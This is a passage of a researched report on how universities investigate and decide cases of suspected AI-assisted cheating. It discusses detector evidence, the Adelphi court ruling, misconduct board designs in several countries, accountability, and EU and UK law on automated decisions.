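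This is strong evidence that something broke the link between the two exams, but the scores can't show what it was. Chatbot answers would break it, and so would students copying from each other or a final that tested different knowledge. When Topaz and Bahl simulated honest classes whose two exams measured unrelated abilities, 41% produced a pattern at least as extreme as the real one. They know of no public account that the final covered different material, but that information comes from outside the scores.

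The scores are much weaker evidence against any one student. In Topaz and Bahl's model, about 31% of students score at least ten points higher or lower on a second exam through luck alone, even in an ordinary year. An honest student can panic in the exam room, and a student who used AI at home may still know the subject well enough to pass. Topaz and Bahl conclude that the scores can't identify who cheated and can't by themselves justify a sanction. Serrano voided the midterm for everyone, which fits evidence about a whole class better than individual charges would, though honest students also lost their marks.

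Another piece of evidence at Brown was that many papers skipped the standard short proof of one result and used the same roundabout argument that ChatGPT gave when Serrano entered the question. An investigator can ask a particular student why they chose that argument. Some study partners had also handed in nearly identical papers with identical errors, which suggests copying at least as much as AI use.

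### How panel members weigh evidence

York's misconduct panels decide cases on the balance of probabilities. At the time of Nowak's interviews, in late 2022 and early 2023, the score they saw was usually Turnitin's text-matching percentage. Only the last four interviews touched on generative AI.

All ten panel members said the percentage proved nothing by itself. One called it a "starting point", and another searched Google for the source of a suspicious passage. But they also relied on the report because it was the most tangible evidence they had. One said that without it, "we've got pretty much nothing". When a panel suspected that a student had bought an essay, members were reluctant to rely on an analysis of the language, even though the standard of proof didn't rule it out.

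This caution protects students from hunches, but it also favours numerical evidence. A detector score would look as tangible to these panels as a text match, even though it gives them no source to check. Nowak's ten interviewees all worked in the humanities and social sciences at one university that doesn't have Turnitin's AI detector, so we can only guess how they would treat such a score.

The panels also received the Turnitin report as a fixed PDF, so they couldn't click through to the matching sources. Members disagreed about what counted as a lot of matches. One admitted to spending less time on cases than they deserved, and another warned of "snap judgements" when many cases arrived at once.

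### Does asking for drafts shift the burden of proof?

Bassett and colleagues argue that asking students for drafts often shifts the burden of proof onto them. The university has to prove misconduct, but a student asked for drafts can reasonably feel that they now have to prove their innocence. Brewton-Parker Christian University in Georgia states that students are responsible for proving originality. Bassett and colleagues also object to software that records every keystroke, because students will write more timidly if they know that someone may replay their first attempts. A browsing history is even more intrusive because it can reveal a student's health, religion or love life. If it shows a visit to ChatGPT, it still doesn't show what the student asked.

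Inviting evidence doesn't shift the burden of proof to the student, as long as the student doesn't lose the case for having none. Ines was much better off because she could show her version history. If the university had refused to look at it, it would have protected her privacy but weakened her defense. A reviewer can also ask for less, such as the history of one document, and let the student choose what else to offer.

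The difficulty with this reply is that if having a history counts in a student's favour, lacking one must count at least a little against them. On the figures in the table, 40% of honest flagged students and 95% of dishonest ones have no such history, so its absence multiplies the odds of guilt by about 2.4. Bassett and colleagues say that missing evidence doesn't strengthen an allegation at all. That is wrong as a statement about probability but sensible as a rule for hearings, at least when nobody told students to keep their drafts, because without the rule honest students without a history would suffer for an ordinary habit.

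Bassett and colleagues say universities should announce any such requirement in the assignment instructions. That is fairer, but it also changes how strongly a history, or the lack of one, counts as evidence. Suppose that after the announcement 95% of honest students keep a history, and 30% of dishonest ones manage to fake one. A missing history then multiplies the odds of guilt by 14, while a good one divides them by only about three, compared with 12 before. An honest student who forgot to switch on version tracking therefore faces more suspicion than before, and needs another way to show authorship, such as a viva or a supervised piece of writing.

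Even then, Bassett and colleagues hold that a student under investigation may stay silent. But they would let an instructor fail a student who refuses to discuss the work when that discussion is part of the assessment. The university can therefore withhold a mark it has no basis for awarding without treating the refusal as a confession.

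## Who should decide, and who answers for the decision?

Good evidence helps an accused student only if someone is responsible for weighing it. At Adelphi University, a private university near New York City, a professor and an integrity office each seem to have thought the other was responsible, and a court later overturned the result.

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, was in an Adelphi programme that gives autistic students extra support. On 7 November 2024 he handed in a history essay that one of the programme's tutors had helped him with. The professor gave it a zero ten days later, met Newby on 20 November, and reported him to the university's academic integrity officer the same day. The professor cited a Turnitin score of 100% in the report, concluded that AI had produced the essay, and recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity.

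Newby objected in writing at once. He denied using AI and cited two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, which had put the chance of AI writing at 0%. On 3 December the officer sent him a notice that the professor "has found you responsible" for a violation. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses.

The professor believed he had made a referral, but the integrity office treated it as a finding. In an email the next day, he told Newby he had thought the office would consider the file and make its own decision. Instead, he wrote, "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again".

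Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining that he had not been given a fair hearing or an adviser. Two days later the same officer refused the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and concluded that the professor's evidence met the university's standards.

On 28 January 2026, a New York trial court annulled the finding and the refusal. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), found that the professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended, and that the officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors. Marber also found that Adelphi's code of conduct, which promised students an adviser of their choice and a "meaningful opportunity to be heard", covered plagiarism cases, although Adelphi argued that only its separate integrity code applied. A right of appeal, in Marber's view, meant little if the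 officer who had issued the decision also heard the appeal. Marber ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

The court did not rule on whether Newby had used AI, because a New York court reviewing discipline at a private university considers only whether the university acted arbitrarily or departed from its own rules. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* wrongly reported that the court had found he did not use AI to cheat. He may well have written every word, but the ruling doesn't depend on that. According to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish article based on a report in The Times, the professor explained the 100% score as the probability that AI had generated the essay. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text it flags as AI-generated, so the professor or someone reporting the case misread it.

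Some of the court's reasons are better than others. The professor's email was not a retraction, since he never wrote that he had changed his mind about the essay. But it still damaged the officer's case, because the notice gave no ground except the professor's conclusion, which he had not meant to be final. The two favourable detector results were weak evidence, since a family can keep trying tools until one gives the result they want, just as an instructor can. The officer could have given them little weight, but only after considering them.

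The penalty was only a workshop, but according to Newsday, a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion, and the family spent a six-figure sum on the case. Adelphi told the court that the professor had relied on his ten years of teaching and the content of the essay as well as on Turnitin. That is a fair defence of his suspicion, but it doesn't explain what the officer and the unnamed faculty group added to it.

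### Many hands and the nearest person

Van de Poel, Royakkers, Zwart and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, define the problem of many hands as a situation in which one can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome, but none of its members. The Adelphi case comes close to this. The professor could say he only reported a suspicion, the officer could say the professor had already reached a conclusion, and the faculty group could say it only checked the evidence against a standard. Turnitin could point to its warnings.

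Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that people give up on individual responsibility too early. On his account, someone is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance that comes from negligence is no excuse. Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described precisely. The question of who should have considered the evidence Newby sent in has a short answer, unlike the broader question of who is responsible for what happened to him. The officer had that evidence, so Adelphi was not a case of many hands by the strict definition.

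Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it clears one person it clears everyone, and then no one is responsible. In misconduct cases, the excuse becomes "If I had missed something, the panel would have caught it." Take the 90 false flags from the earlier example with a 10% base rate, and suppose that an instructor, an officer and a panel would each catch 60% of the false accusations that reached them if they examined the cases properly. About six would get past all three. If the officer and the panel assume that the instructor has done the checking, their reviews add nothing and 36 get through, each with three approvals on file. The actual benefit of three proper checks would be smaller than this, because the same smooth prose can mislead all three reviewers.

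When something goes wrong, the blame may fall on the person closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the human operator takes the damage and the technology is protected. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters, one of which set off the accident when it clogged.

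An instructor with no time to check flags can end up like those operators, but the professor at Adelphi had more control. He gave Newby a zero three days before asking him about the essay, so he deserved some of the criticism he received. Elish does not think every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians, partly because months of inquiry had established the cause before the public heard of it. A university is more likely to blame the right person if it keeps a record of who did what.

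Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability. But she draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's list of four barriers to accountability in computing, one of which is owning software without being liable for it. Newby sued only Adelphi. It would be unreasonable to hold Turnitin responsible for a misconduct finding, since the company knows neither the course rules nor the student. But it controls the model and knows the model's error rates better than any customer. A university could make Turnitin answer for those error rates through a contract that requires it to disclose test results and explain disputed scores to an appeal panel.

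Thompson's remedy is to make somebody responsible for the design of an organisation, as well as for the decisions people make within it. This overseer has to be independent enough to criticise the procedure and know it well enough to see where it will fail. These requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an office tend to be friends with those who work there. Thompson admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more hands, and insists that the new people have precisely defined duties. Anyone at Adelphi whose job was to read the procedure once a year would probably have noticed that appeals went back to the officer who had made the decision.

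### The instructor alone

An instructor knows what the class was told about AI, has read the student's earlier work and can discuss the essay with the student within days. Letting the instructor decide is the quickest and cheapest arrangement, but it makes one person the accuser, investigator and judge, so universities that allow it often attach conditions.

At the University of Minnesota, the instructor meets the student and then decides whether dishonesty is more likely than not. Instructors may lower a grade for dishonesty only if they report the case to a central office, the Office for Community Standards. Instructors at the University of Rochester must consult the chair of the honesty board about any grade penalty, so that students in different courses get similar treatment. In the Netherlands, HZ University of Applied Sciences' *Exam Fraud Regulations and Rules of Conduct Tests and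 Exams* (2026) allow an examiner to treat some kinds of faulty citation as a mistake during a student's first six months and mark the paper accordingly. The examiner must always report more serious cases, such as handing in a paper that somebody else wrote.

The process typically fails when an instructor and a student settle the case privately. Gabriel Lozano, a student at the University of California San Diego, says Turnitin flagged his work seven weeks into a history course. Under the university's procedure, the instructor reports a suspected student to the Academic Integrity Office, and a student who denies the charge goes through a formal review. Lozano's professor instead let him choose between redoing several assignments and having the office investigate. He redid them, and considers himself lucky compared with other students he has heard about.

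An innocent student has good reason to accept such an offer, since a few evenings of extra work are better than any risk of suspension. But the student then has no finding to appeal, and the university never learns that its software flagged someone who says he wrote the work himself. Minnesota's rule would stop an instructor from quietly entering a zero. It is less clear that the rule covers an order to redo the work, which needn't change the grade.

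### A central integrity officer

Staff in a central office see cases from every department, so they can notice that one instructor refers ten times as many students as a colleague, or that two lecturers punish the same conduct very differently. A central office also takes the decision away from a teacher who may be angry or may have to go on teaching the student.

Adelphi shows how this can fail. When an officer receives a confident report with a score of 100%, it is easier to record the professor's conclusion than to reach their own. If the officer does that, the student has to overturn a finding that the office did not reach itself. An office with a single decision-maker also has nobody else to hear the appeal. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026), a note on Newby's case from a law firm that works with private schools, recommends giving the appeal to someone who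 took no part in the original decision. A small college without a second trained officer could use a dean or borrow an officer from a neighbouring college.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if nobody knows who they are. The officer at Adelphi wrote that a group of faculty had agreed with the professor. If he had named them and attached their reasons, Newby could have replied to them, and the court could have seen whether they had looked at Newby's evidence.

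### Dutch examination boards

In the Netherlands, national law gives the power to punish exam fraud to an examination board, which also determines whether students have met the requirements for a degree. At HZ, an examiner who suspects fraud must report it to the board within five working days and supply the evidence. A hearing committee offers to hear the student within two working weeks of the report. The student may bring an adviser and has two working days to comment on the minutes. The committee then writes up its findings and advises the board. The board makes the decision and sends it to the student in writing, mentioning the right to appeal to a separate Examination Appeals Board. On paper, nobody in this process simply adopts another person's conclusion. Missing the time limits doesn't affect the case.

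The boards also include people from outside the course. HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht's *HU Examination Board Regulations 2026-2027* require the board to have at least three members, including someone who knows about testing policy and someone from outside the institution.

Leiden University's *Rules and Regulations of the Board of Examiners* (2026), which cover its programmes in security studies and crisis management, require the board to establish fraud beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the balance of probabilities. A 75% probability of a breach would be enough for a finding at most American universities, but not at Leiden. An examiner may still talk with any student about a written assignment to see whether they have met the course's aims, and may change the grade as a result. This sensibly separates marking from punishment, though an examiner who can't prove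 fraud might be tempted to use the conversation to punish the student anyway. The student can at least appeal against a decision by the examiner or the board within six weeks. The University of Groningen allows the same time for appeals against decisions by its law faculty's board.

In other respects Leiden University promises less than HZ does. Its board "may" hold a hearing, so a student has no guarantee of one. The regulations reserve a few kinds of decision for the full board and let its executive committee take the rest, including those on fraud. That committee can consist of the chair or deputy chair and an official secretary, so a fraud finding issued in the board's name may come from two people, one of them an administrator.

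These boards can fail by treating a plausible suspicion as a tested one. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* describes a Groningen student whose examination board and appeals board both concluded that AI had invented three references in a thesis. A judge found a matching source for each with a simple search. In an older kind of case, about paraphrased sources, Folia reports that judges repeatedly asked an examination board to explain its decision and received contradictory answers. Legal powers and a separate appeals board did not help when nobody had done a simple check or written down a settled reason.

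### Swedish boards with a judge and students

Sweden goes further in taking these decisions away from teachers. Stockholm University's *Disciplinary matters and expulsion* says staff must report a substantiated suspicion and departments may not impose discipline themselves. The university's legal division investigates, and a disciplinary committee decides.

National law sets each board's membership. *The Higher Education Ordinance (1993:100)* (1993), which the Swedish Council for Higher Education (UHR) publishes in English, requires the vice-chancellor as chair, a lawyer who is or has been a permanent judge, a teacher and up to two students. The accused student may address the board and can normally be present when others do. The board can issue a warning or suspend the student for up to six months in total, and the student can appeal to an administrative court. The vice-chancellor can also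 give a warning without a hearing, which the student may then ask the board to review. This seems a reasonable way to handle minor cases.

Having students on the board partly addresses the argument that those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. Student members know how people their age write and how a vague AI rule looks to a student. At Linnaeus University, the student union appoints them, according to the university's *Disciplinary measures and the disciplinary board*, so they don't owe their seats to management. But the board needs only three members for a valid decision, and only the chair and the lawyer have to be among them, so it can suspend a student without any student members present.

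The vice-chancellor's role is the weakest part of this design because the same person is responsible for the investigation, decides whether the case goes to the board, and then chairs the board. Staff do most of the investigating and the judge provides some balance, but the vice-chancellor has already taken a view of the case by referring it to the board. Adelphi's design was worse because it combined the roles of decision and appeal, whereas Swedish appeals go to an outside court.

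A board may fail to explain its decision even when a judge sits on it. SUHF's *Fall 1* (2024), a workshop case from the association of Swedish universities, describes a board that suspended a nursing student for eight weeks. As far as the court could tell, the teachers had not used an AI detector. They suspected AI because the language differed from the student's earlier writing and the references were missing or wrong, and they estimated that AI had written about 30% of the text. The board summarised the accusation and the student's reply but didn't explain which offence it had found or why. An appeal court lifted the suspension after the student submitted several drafts and a statement from a former language teacher who had helped with the text. A Swedish suspension takes effect at once unless the board decides otherwise, so a student who wins on appeal may already have missed teaching.

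Boards like these have more AI cases to decide. The Local's *Number of AI cheats more than treble at Swedish universities* (2026) reports that Swedish universities disciplined 851 students over AI tools in 2025, up from 237 the year before. They made up more than a third of the 2,328 students warned or suspended. Cases of ordinary plagiarism fell from 1,338 to 755.

The table compares the arrangements for a contested case of suspected AI writing.

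| Institution | Who refers | Who investigates | Who decides | What the student gets in writing | Who hears the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi, in Newby's case | Professor | Integrity officer, with unnamed faculty | Officer, who recorded the professor's conclusion | A notice with no reasons of its own | The same officer |
| University of Minnesota | Instructor | Instructor | Instructor, who must report to a central office before any grade penalty | Rules leave this to the central process | Central office handles due process |
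| HZ University of Applied Sciences | Examiner | Hearing committee | Examination board | Minutes of the hearing and a decision | Separate appeals board |
| Leiden University | Examiner | Board of examiners | Board or its executive committee | A decision | Separate appeals board |
| Stockholm University | Any member of staff, through the department | Legal division | Disciplinary committee, or the vice-chancellor for a warning | A decision | Administrative court |

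### Reviewers who work for the proctoring company

Some companies that sell remote proctoring also employ people to watch the clips their software flags. These reviewers can throw out obvious mistakes, such as a cat on the keyboard or a poster the software took for a second face, before a university spends time on them. Someone who watches clips all day may also judge them better than a lecturer who sees three a year.

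These reviewers don't know whether the lecturer allowed a calculator or whether the student has permission to leave the screen because of a medical condition. They also fail Thompson's test of independence, since their employer sells the software that raised the flag. The company may not want to tell a customer that most of its flags are worthless, or it may prefer to dismiss difficult clips quickly because it pays reviewers by the hour. The university can't see either problem if it receives only the clips the company forwards, which carry added authority because a human has reviewed them.

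Leiden University's regulations suggest how to limit this role. An invigilator there, whether on campus or online, reports what happened on a form that the student also fills in and receives a copy of. The Board of Examiners then decides. Under a rule like this, a company reviewer would be a witness at most. This typically fails when a busy instructor treats the company's label, such as "high-risk behaviour confirmed", as the finding. To guard against that, a university could require the full recording in every referred case and have its own staff check a sample of the clips that the reviewers dismissed.

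### Refusing detector evidence

A university can also limit what the decision-maker may consider. Dagens PS reports that Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins forbid teachers to use AI detectors as evidence in accusations against students. The Straits Times reported that Yale bans or advises against relying on detectors as the main evidence, which could still allow a score to support a case against a student. Glasgow uses no detectors, and Australian Catholic University has since switched its own off. The University of Rochester does not ban them but warns that uploading a student's personal details to a detector may break the federal privacy law on education records.

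A clear ban on detector scores protects students from the circular reasoning that a score can lead to, and spares panels an argument about error rates that few of their members can follow. In Newby's case, it would have removed both the 100% score used against him and the two 0% scores in his defence, unless the university banned scores only as evidence against students. That one-sided rule would be defensible because the university has the burden of proof, but students would soon learn to try different detectors until they got a favourable result.

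Even if a university bans detector scores, someone still has to decide the case, and instructors who never use a detector can misjudge whether a student used AI. Aldan Creo, a graduate student writing alongside Lozano, was accused over homework that detectors hadn't flagged, and was told in office hours to "write more like a human" next time. The Swedish teachers who reported the nursing student relied on their own impression of the language. A ban is also hard to enforce, because an instructor can paste an essay into a free detector and then report only that the style seemed odd. The university would at least make this riskier by asking everyone who refers a case to state in writing whether they have seen a score.

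### The duties in Ines's case

The best parts of these designs fit together fairly well for contested cases. The instructor refers the case but doesn't decide it. An investigator collects evidence on both sides, as HZ's hearing committee does, and a panel with a student member weighs it. Any appeal goes to people who had no earlier part in the case. An instructor can still settle a minor case that the student admits, as long as a central office receives a report and the student knows they could have asked for a hearing. Newby's workshop would not have qualified as minor under this rule, because he denied the charge and it would have counted against him later.

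This takes more staff time than Adelphi's procedure did, and a university may reasonably prefer to drop the accusation and set a new exercise when only one homework exercise is disputed. Involving more people also creates more chances for someone to assume that somebody else has checked, so each person needs a decision that only they make. The experiment by Kupfer and colleagues suggested that naming people may not make them more careful, but it can let the university see afterwards which check nobody made, as long as each person wrote down what they did at the time.

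It would also be unfair to name someone who has no power over the outcome, since that would only build a crumple zone into the procedure. The instructor must be free to ignore a flag, the panel to dismiss a case that the investigator believes in, and the person responsible for the detector to switch it off. In Ines's case, with its score of 64% and two articles that don't exist, the duties could look like this:

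| Named role | Decision this person cannot delegate | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy vice-chancellor for education | Whether the university uses a detector, and at what score anyone should look at an essay | The tests behind that choice, the contract terms on error rates, and the date of the next review |
| Course instructor | Whether there is enough reason to refer Ines | The AI rule as students received it, the two references, and whether the instructor saw the score before reading the essay |
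| Integrity officer, as investigator | Whether the inquiry is complete, including anything that might clear her | The searches for the two articles, the version history, and Ines's account with her corrections |
| Panel chair, with the panel | Whether a breach is more likely than not, and which penalty fits it | Signed reasons that stand without the score and respond to each point in her defence |
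| Appeal chair from another faculty | Whether the finding and the penalty stand | A statement of no earlier involvement, the reasons, and a note to the deputy vice-chancellor about any fault in the procedure |
| Registrar | Whether Ines's marks and file match the final outcome | The date of each correction, and who else received the original finding |

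## When does the law require a human decision?

No law obliges Ines's university to assign a decision to each of six named people. European data protection law comes closest to requiring a human decision in every serious case. British law had the same rule, but since February 2026 it has mostly required a person only when the student asks for one. In the United States, the Constitution can give students at public universities a right to a hearing. In the leading cases, the courts assumed that a person would hear the student but did not require it.

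### The European rule on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still let software alone decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, and can give their side and contest the decision.

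A student's essay falls within the GDPR. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in a case brought by an Irish trainee accountant that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. For the GDPR to require a human decision, the effect on the student must also be serious enough. Expulsion plainly qualifies, and a zero that makes a student fail the year probably does, but an invitation to discuss an essay does not. Newby's workshop at Adelphi would be a borderline case, because it would have counted against him later.

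Most arguments about Article 22 are about the word "solely". If it meant that no person took any part, an organisation could avoid the article by having someone press a button. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities therefore discount token involvement and look for a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. A Dutch court took a similar view after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts because its software had flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that Uber failed to show meaningful human intervention in three of the four cases. It had not heard the drivers' side, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to reverse the software's result. A university that accuses a student of cheating because of a flag is in much the same position. It would have to show what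 its reviewer knew and was free to do, and a signature on a form would not be enough.

### SCHUFA: when the score is itself the decision

A university might argue that its detector only produces a number and that a panel decides. The German credit agency SCHUFA made the same argument in the case that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA had given a loan applicant, OQ, a poor credit score, and a bank had refused the loan. When OQ asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and maintained that its customers made the decisions. Turnitin similarly tells its customers that it supplies data but does not determine misconduct.

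An analysis by Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious. The dispute was about whether a score could be a decision; nobody disputed that software alone produced the scores or that refusing credit was serious enough. The Court relied on the German judges' account that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores and that an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost every case. It concluded that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient draws strongly on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the involvement of the bank's staff did not change this, because they followed the score nearly every time.

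The Court had a practical reason to read Article 22 so broadly. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ would have had no way to question the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA, having refused nothing, would have owed no explanation. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling requires the agency, not just the lender, to comply with Article 22. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody invokes it. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case then went back to Germany for a decision on whether a national exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

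### A panel that routinely follows the detector

No court seems to have applied SCHUFA to an AI-text detector, and the ruling's wording is about credit agencies and contracts, but its reasoning could easily extend to detectors. If a panel convicts almost every student whose essay scores above 60% and rarely asks for anything beyond the detector's report, the score in effect determines the outcome, even though the members may meet and vote. A judge who followed SCHUFA would have good grounds to treat the score as the decision, and the university would then need one of the three exceptions.

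A high conviction rate does not by itself prove that a panel draws strongly on the score. In the earlier example with a 10% base rate, reviewers who talked to the students would still uphold 750 of the 890 flags, or 84%. A panel that simply followed the score would uphold all 890. In a set of only 12 cases, the reviewers who talked to the students would also uphold every flag about one time in eight, so a small college could not tell the two panels apart by their conviction rates. Cases in which the score and the other evidence disagree are more informative. If the panel clears students who have convincing version histories despite high scores, it is deciding for itself.

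The software company's position also differs, because SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account, whereas a detector company usually processes essays on the university's behalf. That leaves the university legally responsible for both the score and the finding. A student is therefore less likely to face the gap in protection that worried the Court, but the university may still be unable to explain the score. In 2025, in a case about the Austrian business of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over an algorithm alone is not enough. Turnitin's highlighted sentences would show Ines which passages the model flagged, but not why.

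SCHUFA is little help to the student if the flag only prompts an inquiry and the panel bases its finding on other evidence. The student might argue that opening the inquiry is an automated decision, because a long investigation is itself a burden. That argument is weak if an instructor looks at the essay before referring it. It would be much stronger if the university's system automatically withheld degrees from all flagged students.

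None of the exceptions fits automatic findings of misconduct well. A student who would lose a university place by refusing consent has not freely given it. National law could authorise such findings, but the Dutch and Swedish laws on student discipline give the decision to human boards. The remaining exception, for contracts, is the part of Article 22 that EU governments now want to loosen.

### Would the pending reform change Article 22?

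In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. The draft would recast Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which an organisation may let software decide alone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

Several member states objected too. The Council's presidency returned to a prohibition with limited exemptions in an April explanatory note, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Its May compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions but still relaxes the test for contracts. Under an accompanying recital, an organisation that claims automation is necessary for a contract would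 not have to show that only software could make the decision.

At present, if a person could make a decision well, that can count against the claim that automating it is necessary. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to past disputes, including the one over the drivers' accounts. They concluded that the amendments would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary even though a person could have made the decision.

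A university that has a contract with its students could try the same argument, claiming that nobody can closely read 10,000 essays. The argument should fail for expulsions, which are rare enough for a panel to hear each one. It might succeed for small penalties, but the Council's text keeps the student's right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If it did, Ines's zero could stand unless she objected.

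None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final text could start only after the European Parliament had settled its own position.

### The AI Act covers exams, but probably not essays

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with heavy duties for those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these by purpose, and point 3(d) covers systems intended for monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests, at any level of education. Software that monitors a student through a webcam in an online exam clearly qualifies. Whether essay detectors qualify depends on how the words "during tests" are interpreted.

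Under the Commission's draft interpretation of May 2026, point 3(d) covers only systems that both monitor and detect, and do so in a controlled setting such as a supervised written or oral exam. The exam can be on campus or online, and the software can work live or afterwards. Checking homework, essays or other assignments for plagiarism or improper collaboration falls outside point 3(d), because students usually write them unsupervised and the check happens after they hand the work in. The draft gives the example of comparing work with a database of existing texts. The same reasons apply to AI-text detectors, so a detector that a university runs on coursework is probably not high-risk under point 3(d).

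Using a detector would probably fall outside the draft's reading in two harder cases. In the first, students type an essay in a supervised room and the university runs the files through a detector that evening. The essay is a test, but the detector never monitored anyone. The second is the take-home midterm at Brown University, which counted towards the grade but was unsupervised.

A university could also bring a detector into another high-risk category by misusing it. Point 3(b) covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, and the Commission's draft limits this to assessment that counts towards a final result. An instructor who took off marks in proportion to a detector's percentage would in effect be using it to grade. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than an ordinary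 user's.

Leaving coursework out is odd because the Act would then regulate proctoring software but not essay detectors, whose mistakes are harder to catch. Privacy could justify the distinction, since filming a student at home for two hours is more intrusive than analysing an essay, but a student accused over an essay can face the same expulsion.

Even for exams, the Commission's draft contains a doubtful exemption for AI systems that a human proctor uses to confirm or refute an existing suspicion about a student. The draft treats such a system as merely improving on completed human work, so it is not high-risk. But the AI's report of unusual keystrokes may be what leads to a charge, and a proctor who is already suspicious is in a poor position to question it. The exemption also fits poorly with the Act's rule that a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. A program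 that evaluates a student's typing and mouse movements for signs of cheating seems to profile the student.

### Oversight of exam monitoring from December 2027

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the university, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 86, anyone seriously harmed by a decision based on the system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

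These duties apply from 2 December 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, and the political deal behind it covered education, among other areas, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Separately from its high-risk rules, the Act bans systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so proctoring software that flags a student for looking nervous may be illegal even if a university supervises it well.

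Awareness of automation bias is the least reliable of these safeguards, since explaining the typical errors to Skitka's students prevented only some of those errors. Authority and support matter more, because a reviewer with 200 clips to watch in a morning may know about automation bias and still have no time to guard against it.

The AI Act regulates how people supervise a system but does not require a person to make the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether software may decide alone. It does not apply if the panel gives Ines's 64% score some weight but does not draw strongly on it. The detector is probably not high-risk, in which case the AI Act gives her no right to an explanation either. She could still use the GDPR to obtain the personal data the university holds about her, including the score. Whether she could obtain the panel's reasons would depend on national law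 and the university's own rules.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

When Britain left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not affect earlier decisions.

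A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The separate rules for law enforcement in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) use the same test. When a university makes a significant decision this way, it must tell the student and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British university may therefore in principle let software record a zero for Ines, as long as it meets these requirements and has a lawful reason to use her data.

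Stricter limits apply when a solely automated decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health. Connecting a university's detector to its register of disability adjustments would stop the software from unfairly penalising disabled students who have permission to use writing aids, but it would also bring health data into the decision and make the system harder to justify legally. The university can avoid this problem by having a person check the register before deciding, because the decision is then not solely automated.

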